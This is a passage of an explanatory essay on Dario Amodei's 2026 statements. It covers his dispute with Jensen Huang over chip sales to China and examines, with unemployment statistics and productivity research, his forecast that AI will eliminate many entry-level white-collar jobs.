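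Patel's objection about repression is harder to answer. He suggested that a government like North Korea's might need only a mediocre AI to stay in power. China already has much better AI than that, so keeping H200s out would do little to protect Chinese citizens from surveillance. Chip controls have a better chance of limiting what China can do to other countries. Amodei hoped that people might one day have personal AI models that protected them from surveillance, but admitted that he did not know whether this would work.

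### The replies and the charge of self-interest

Huang kept attacking the comparison after April, telling a Stanford class that comparing Nvidia's processors to atomic bombs was "stupid", according to Tom's Hardware. He had complained to Patel that people who made AI sound like a nuclear bomb would make everyone hate and fear it. In July he told Axios that American companies should "absolutely" be free to use Chinese open-weight models (*Nvidia's Jensen Huang defends Chinese AI amid Kimi panic*, 2026).

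The closest Congress came to endorsing the comparison was the AI OVERWATCH Act, which draws a parallel between chip sales and arms sales. But the committee voted too soon after the Bloomberg interview for Amodei's remark to have had much influence.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang* that he saw no sign in the first half of the April interview that Huang thought he was running anything other than an ordinary, though unusually large and profitable, computer hardware business. Huang's view of AI probably explains more of the quarrel than the wording of the comparison does. Refusing to sell to a huge market looks foolish to someone who considers AI an ordinary technology, while anyone who expects it to soon outthink every human expert would see selling to a rival as reckless.

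Both men also accuse the other side of being motivated by money. Huang told Patel that giving up China would harm the United States "all for the benefit of one company". In July he said that some companies wanted regulations "to their advantage", though Axios (2026) noted that he named none. Sacks accused Anthropic in October 2025 of using fear to win favourable regulation, and Quartz described Amodei's essay as a warning from "a podium built out of venture capital". Amodei told Patel that the chip sales went ahead "because there's so much money riding on it", and called the arguments for them "fishy".

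If fewer chips went to China, Anthropic would face weaker Chinese competitors and might find chips easier to buy, while Nvidia would lose billions of dollars in sales. Amodei took some risk by criticising a supplier and investor, but he sacrificed less than his defenders might suppose. He writes in the essay that Anthropic's value rose more than sixfold in a year when it openly disagreed with the government. These interests are good reasons to check both men's claims about China's chip supply against other evidence. They don't show whether the sales are dangerous, because a company can profit from a policy that is also right.

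Amodei and Huang met at the White House on 29 September 2026, when President Trump gave a lunch for about two dozen chief executives. *Jensen Huang questioned Dario Amodei's AI warnings at the White House* (Stan, 2026), which relies on a Wall Street Journal report with unnamed sources, says Huang and other executives asked Amodei about his public warnings. *黄仁勋等科技领袖私下游说Anthropic CEO 质疑AI警告过于极端* (凤凰网, 2026), a fuller Chinese summary of the same report, says the conversation took place after the lunch, in the Roosevelt Room, where a smaller group was settling a statement of AI safety principles. The executives asked why he described the abilities and risks of AI models in such extreme terms. Amodei answered that it was important to be honest with the public and not to play down the risks.

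Neither account mentions chip sales or North Korea, so the exchange was about Amodei's warnings in general. Huang was leading a campaign at the time to rename AI "super intelligence", even though he thought Amodei exaggerated what it could do.

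## The warning about white-collar jobs

At Davos Amodei also warned about jobs, making three separate claims that news reports often combined. He said AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs, in fields such as law, finance, consulting and software. He also said the economy could grow by 5% to 10% a year while 10% of workers were unemployed. Finally, he said governments of any ideology would have to redistribute the gains.

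Amodei first made the claim about entry-level jobs in May 2025, giving a timescale of one to five years in Axios' *Behind the Curtain*. He stood by it in the Bloomberg interview. According to Stellar Moments, he now put the losses about four and a half years away, close to the far end of his original range.

The growth and unemployment figures come from the Wall Street Journal interview. Chiang's transcript of the interview and PYMNTS's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Says AI Could Increase Both Economic Growth* both give 10% unemployment. Some reports give a higher figure, including AI Coachella Valley's *Anthropic CEO Warns of 10–20% Unemployment Alongside GDP Growth at Davos* (2026). That range most likely comes from the Axios article, in which Amodei warns of 10% to 20% unemployment. The difference is large, since US unemployment peaked at 10% after the 2008 financial crisis and last reached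 20% in the Great Depression.

### Growth without jobs

Fast growth normally reduces unemployment, because companies need more workers to produce more. The American economist Arthur Okun measured the relationship in 1962. A common modern version of Okun's law is:

change in unemployment rate ≈ −0.5 × (growth − trend growth)

Trend growth is the rate that keeps unemployment steady, about 2% a year in the United States. Growth of 5% should therefore cut unemployment by 1.5 percentage points in a year. Growth of 10% should cut it by 4 points, enough to bring today's rate close to zero.

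Amodei told the Journal that fast growth and high unemployment had never occurred together. Strictly speaking, they did in 1935, when US output grew by about 9% and around a fifth of the labour force was out of work. But the country was recovering from a slump and unemployment was falling, as Okun's law predicts. Fast growth that pushed unemployment up to 10% would be new.

Amodei thinks AI could displace people in many industries at once because it "moves up the cognitive waterline". Earlier machines usually took over one kind of work, and people moved to another. A paralegal who retrains as a financial analyst may find that AI does that job too. Amodei expects more jobs in the physical world, where robots are improving more slowly, but office workers can't all become electricians in a year or two.

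Unemployment can rise while the economy grows if output per worker grows faster than total output. If output grows by 5% a year and output per worker by 8%, employment shrinks by nearly 3% a year. With a constant labour force, unemployment would then go from 4% to 10% in a little over two years. But American output per worker usually grows by only 1% to 2% a year, so AI would have to raise that rate at least fourfold to reach 8%. The extra output would also need buyers while millions of people lost their wages.

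### From automated tasks to unemployed people

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026) put the US labour force at 170.7 million in October 2026, with 7.1 million unemployed, or 4.1%. At a rate of 10%, 17.1 million people would be unemployed, 10 million more.

The government doesn't publish a figure for entry-level white-collar jobs, so how that compares with half of them depends on which jobs count. Around 100 million Americans work in management, the professions, sales and offices. If a fifth of their jobs are entry-level, roughly the share of American workers who are in their twenties, there are about 20 million such jobs. Losing half would put 10 million people out of work, about enough to reach 10% unemployment.

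But that count includes nurses, teachers and shop assistants. The fields Amodei usually names (business, finance, computing and law) employ only about 18 million people. A fifth of that is 3.6 million, and losing half of those jobs would raise unemployment to about 5.2% even if none of the displaced workers found other work. The mildest scenario in Anthropic's Economic Policy Framework (2026), published in June, has unemployment at about 5%. On this narrower definition, Amodei could be right about entry-level jobs and the national unemployment rate would still look fairly normal.

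The effect could be even smaller, because automating a task does not necessarily put anyone out of work. A law firm that uses AI to review documents may give its junior lawyers other work. If it needs fewer of them, it can leave posts empty when people are promoted or quit. People don't stay in junior posts for long, so a firm can cut most of these posts within a few years without dismissing anyone. Axios expected companies to stop creating new posts first, then leave vacancies unfilled, and only then replace people.

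The graduate who would have had the job may not count as unemployed either. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counts people as unemployed if they have no work, are available for it and have looked for it in the past four weeks, though some workers on temporary layoff need not have looked. A law graduate who waits tables counts as employed, and one who goes back to university without looking for work is outside the labour force.

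### What slows companies down

Amodei conceded in the Bloomberg interview that AI could already do perhaps ten times what companies had managed to deploy. Large companies have tens of thousands of employees who are good at their jobs but still have to learn to use AI, which he said can take years. That makes his five-year limit harder to meet. It also means companies could keep replacing workers for years even if the models stopped improving.

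The gap should be smallest in software, where people took up AI early. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They compared those who adopted AI tools with similar developers who had not. Tools that complete a line of code raised coding activity by 40%. Adding agents that work alongside the developer brought the increase to 140%, and adding agents that work on their own brought it to 180%. But the number of projects rose by only 50% and software releases by 30%.

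Demirer and colleagues found that a near-tripling of coding activity led to less than a third more finished software, which they attribute to the parts of the job that people still do. They estimate an elasticity of substitution between AI and human effort of 0.25, which means that if AI became 10% cheaper relative to human work, developers would use only about 2.5% more of it for each hour of their own. Human work is therefore still hard to replace, which is evidence against rapid job losses. The small increase in finished software is also evidence against growth of 5% to 10% a year.

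### The labour market in autumn 2026

US unemployment fell to 4.0% in November, so the high unemployment Amodei described has not arrived. But *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* (Rainey, 2026) reports that employers cut 6,000 jobs that month, when analysts had expected them to add around 90,000. Unemployment fell because 178,000 people left the labour force, which had shrunk by a million over the year.

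Low immigration is a likelier cause of this than AI. The economist Dean Baker said in Xinhua's *U.S. unexpectedly sheds jobs in November* (2026) that employers had added an average of 47,000 jobs a month over three months. With net immigration near zero, he said, most estimates suggest this is enough to keep unemployment from rising. AI could still have played a part if people have given up looking for jobs that no longer exist, but in October only 448,000 people said they had stopped looking because they believed there was no work for them, and that number had barely changed.

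Unemployment among college graduates aged 25 and over was 2.6% in October, but that is weak evidence against Amodei's warning, because most people finishing a first degree are younger than 25. The Miami Herald cites a report by SignalFire, a venture capital firm, that big technology companies are hiring nearly 50% fewer new graduates than before the pandemic. AI can explain only part of that drop, since technology companies also cut back in 2022 and 2023 after hiring too many people. The newspaper also cites a count of nearly 55,000 layoffs that employers blamed on AI in 2025, about 0.3% of the roughly 20 million layoffs and dismissals in a normal year.

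Payroll records provide better evidence for Amodei. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (2025), which Anthropic cites in its framework, Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues at Stanford used data from ADP, the largest American payroll company. They found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to the least exposed, while employment of older workers in the same occupations held steady or grew. Companies that had stopped hiring juniors but kept their existing staff would produce this pattern, though a 13% relative fall is much smaller than the loss of half of entry-level white-collar jobs that Amodei warned about.

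Anthropic's own head of economics, Peter McCrory, concluded in July 2026 that AI had not materially raised US unemployment. He found that workers whose tasks Claude often automates had fared no worse than others (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s head of economics just explained why we haven’t seen a white-collar bloodbath*). He did not expect AI to raise unemployment noticeably over the next year either. He pointed out that every occupation on the Labor Department's list included tasks Claude could not handle, and that people who knew their field well got more out of Claude. But he agreed that hiring of young workers had softened in jobs exposed to AI. Comparing unemployment by occupation can easily miss these workers, because graduates who have never had a job are not counted under any occupation.

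### Did Amodei change his mind?

On 5 May 2026 Amodei appeared with Jamie Dimon, the head of JPMorgan Chase, and sounded more hopeful. He said that if AI automates 90% of a job, people do the remaining 10%, which expands to fill their time, and they become about ten times as productive. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Dario Amodei spent last year warning of an AI white-collar bloodbath*, called this a change of narrative.

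Amodei mentioned Amdahl's law and the Jevons paradox. Amdahl's law, from computing, is that the part of a task that nobody has sped up limits how much faster the whole task can get. If AI does a share *p* of a job instantly, a worker can do the job at most 1/(1 − *p*) times as fast, which is 10 times at 90% and 100 times at 99%. The Jevons paradox is named after a 19th-century economist who noticed that Britain burned more coal as steam engines became more efficient. Similarly, cheaper legal work might lead people to buy so much more of it that lawyers keep their jobs.

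The hopeful view requires demand to grow as much as productivity. If each lawyer can do ten times as much work, clients must want ten times as much for every lawyer to stay employed, and at 99% automation they must want a hundred times as much. Evidence from software offers little support for this view so far. Demirer and colleagues found that the number of new apps rose moderately but total app use did not increase. Amodei warned that AI was moving faster than earlier technologies, which could cause "this big disruption" before the economy adjusted.

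Bloomberg released two versions of a long interview with Amodei in June. According to the summary published with the transcript of *Inside Anthropic, the $965 Billion AI Juggernaut* (2026), he still expected AI to eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. He was more careful in the longer version, *Inside the Mind of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026). When the interviewer, Emily Chang, asked whether the figure was still 50% or higher, he did not give a number. He said he was as concerned as before, but that he had only ever meant "an order of magnitude for how crazy things could be", which is much harder to disprove than a forecast that half of those jobs will disappear within five years.

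He also told Chang that the productivity gains were "the usual hump", in which people become more productive while AI does 90% of their job but have to find something else to do as it approaches 100%. He said Anthropic was seeing early signs that, for some engineers, it was better to let AI do the work alone. The company also needed more technical staff who could talk to customers, he said, but not every programmer would suit that job.

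A photo caption in Fortune dates Bloomberg's filming to 30 April, five days before Amodei appeared with Dimon, so these interviews don't show that he changed his mind again after May. He probably held both views at once and stressed the hopeful one in front of bankers. His June essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, was gloomier and said that lasting job loss "may be an intrinsic property of the technology" (quoted in Business Today, 2026).

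Jensen Huang has long rejected the warning about jobs. In June 2025 he said he disagreed with almost everything Amodei said about AI, and argued that companies hire more people when they become more productive. Amodei told Bloomberg that his warnings were not "doom marketing" but a call for society to respond. He also said he urges Anthropic's customers to do more with the same staff instead of cutting costs. History supports Huang's argument, but the argument depends on companies choosing to do more rather than cut costs.

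Edwards, an economist interviewed by Platformer, objected to writing off American workers as people who would never work again. But she thought the United States was badly unprepared for mass unemployment, and she wanted it to overhaul unemployment insurance and health care, help people move for work and raise the estate tax. She therefore disagrees with Amodei more about the forecast than about what to do.

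### Measuring the change and paying for it

Amodei's first remedy at Davos was to measure what was happening. Anthropic's Economic Index uses Claude to analyse users' conversations with it while protecting their privacy. It tracks which tasks people use Claude for, in which industries and places, and whether they work with it or hand the task over entirely. Amodei argued that government statistics are too slow and not detailed enough, and that policy made without such data would be "blind". But the index covers one company's product and measures tasks, so it can't show how many people have lost their jobs.

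He also wants those who gain most from AI to pay more tax. In 2025 he suggested to Axios a "token tax" of perhaps 3% of the revenue AI companies earn when people use their models, and admitted that it was against his own interest. Axios thought this could raise trillions of dollars. Raising $1 trillion in a year at that rate would require about $33 trillion in revenue, more than the US economy produced in 2025.

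In January Micklethwait asked Amodei about California's proposed wealth tax, a one-time 5% levy on billionaires. Amodei called it "a great start" but "poorly designed", according to Stellar Moments, and warned other technology executives that they would get badly designed rules if they did not help write better ones. The proposal went on the state's November ballot as Proposition 40.

By June he had turned to the idea of a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone whether or not they work. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic CEO Floats Tax on AI Firms to Fund Universal Income* (2026) reports that, if AI permanently reduced the demand for labour, he would fund the payments by taxing "relevant companies" or raising the capital gains tax.

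Anthropic's framework is more cautious and ties its proposals to the unemployment rate. At around 5%, Anthropic recommends investment accounts for all Americans and wage insurance, which tops up the pay of people who have to take a worse job. At around 10%, it would expand unemployment insurance and support rules that make companies replace workers more slowly, provided the rules apply to every company. It considers new taxes and a basic income only if unemployment passes its historical peaks, and says it is not yet ready to advocate specific policies for that case.

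The unemployment rate is a poor trigger for this purpose. In November it fell while employers cut jobs, and it could stay near 5% even if half the entry-level jobs in the main professions Amodei names disappeared. Anthropic recognises part of the problem and says governments should also watch wages, underemployment and the share of people in the labour force.

Amodei told the Journal that ideology "won't survive reality" and that within a year or two everyone would accept the need for redistribution. Party lines have already blurred a little. In June President Trump, a Republican, talked of "giving back something to the public" (Fortune, 2026). Gavin Newsom, California's Democratic governor, opposed the billionaire tax, arguing like other critics that it would drive the state's richest residents away (TIME, 2026).
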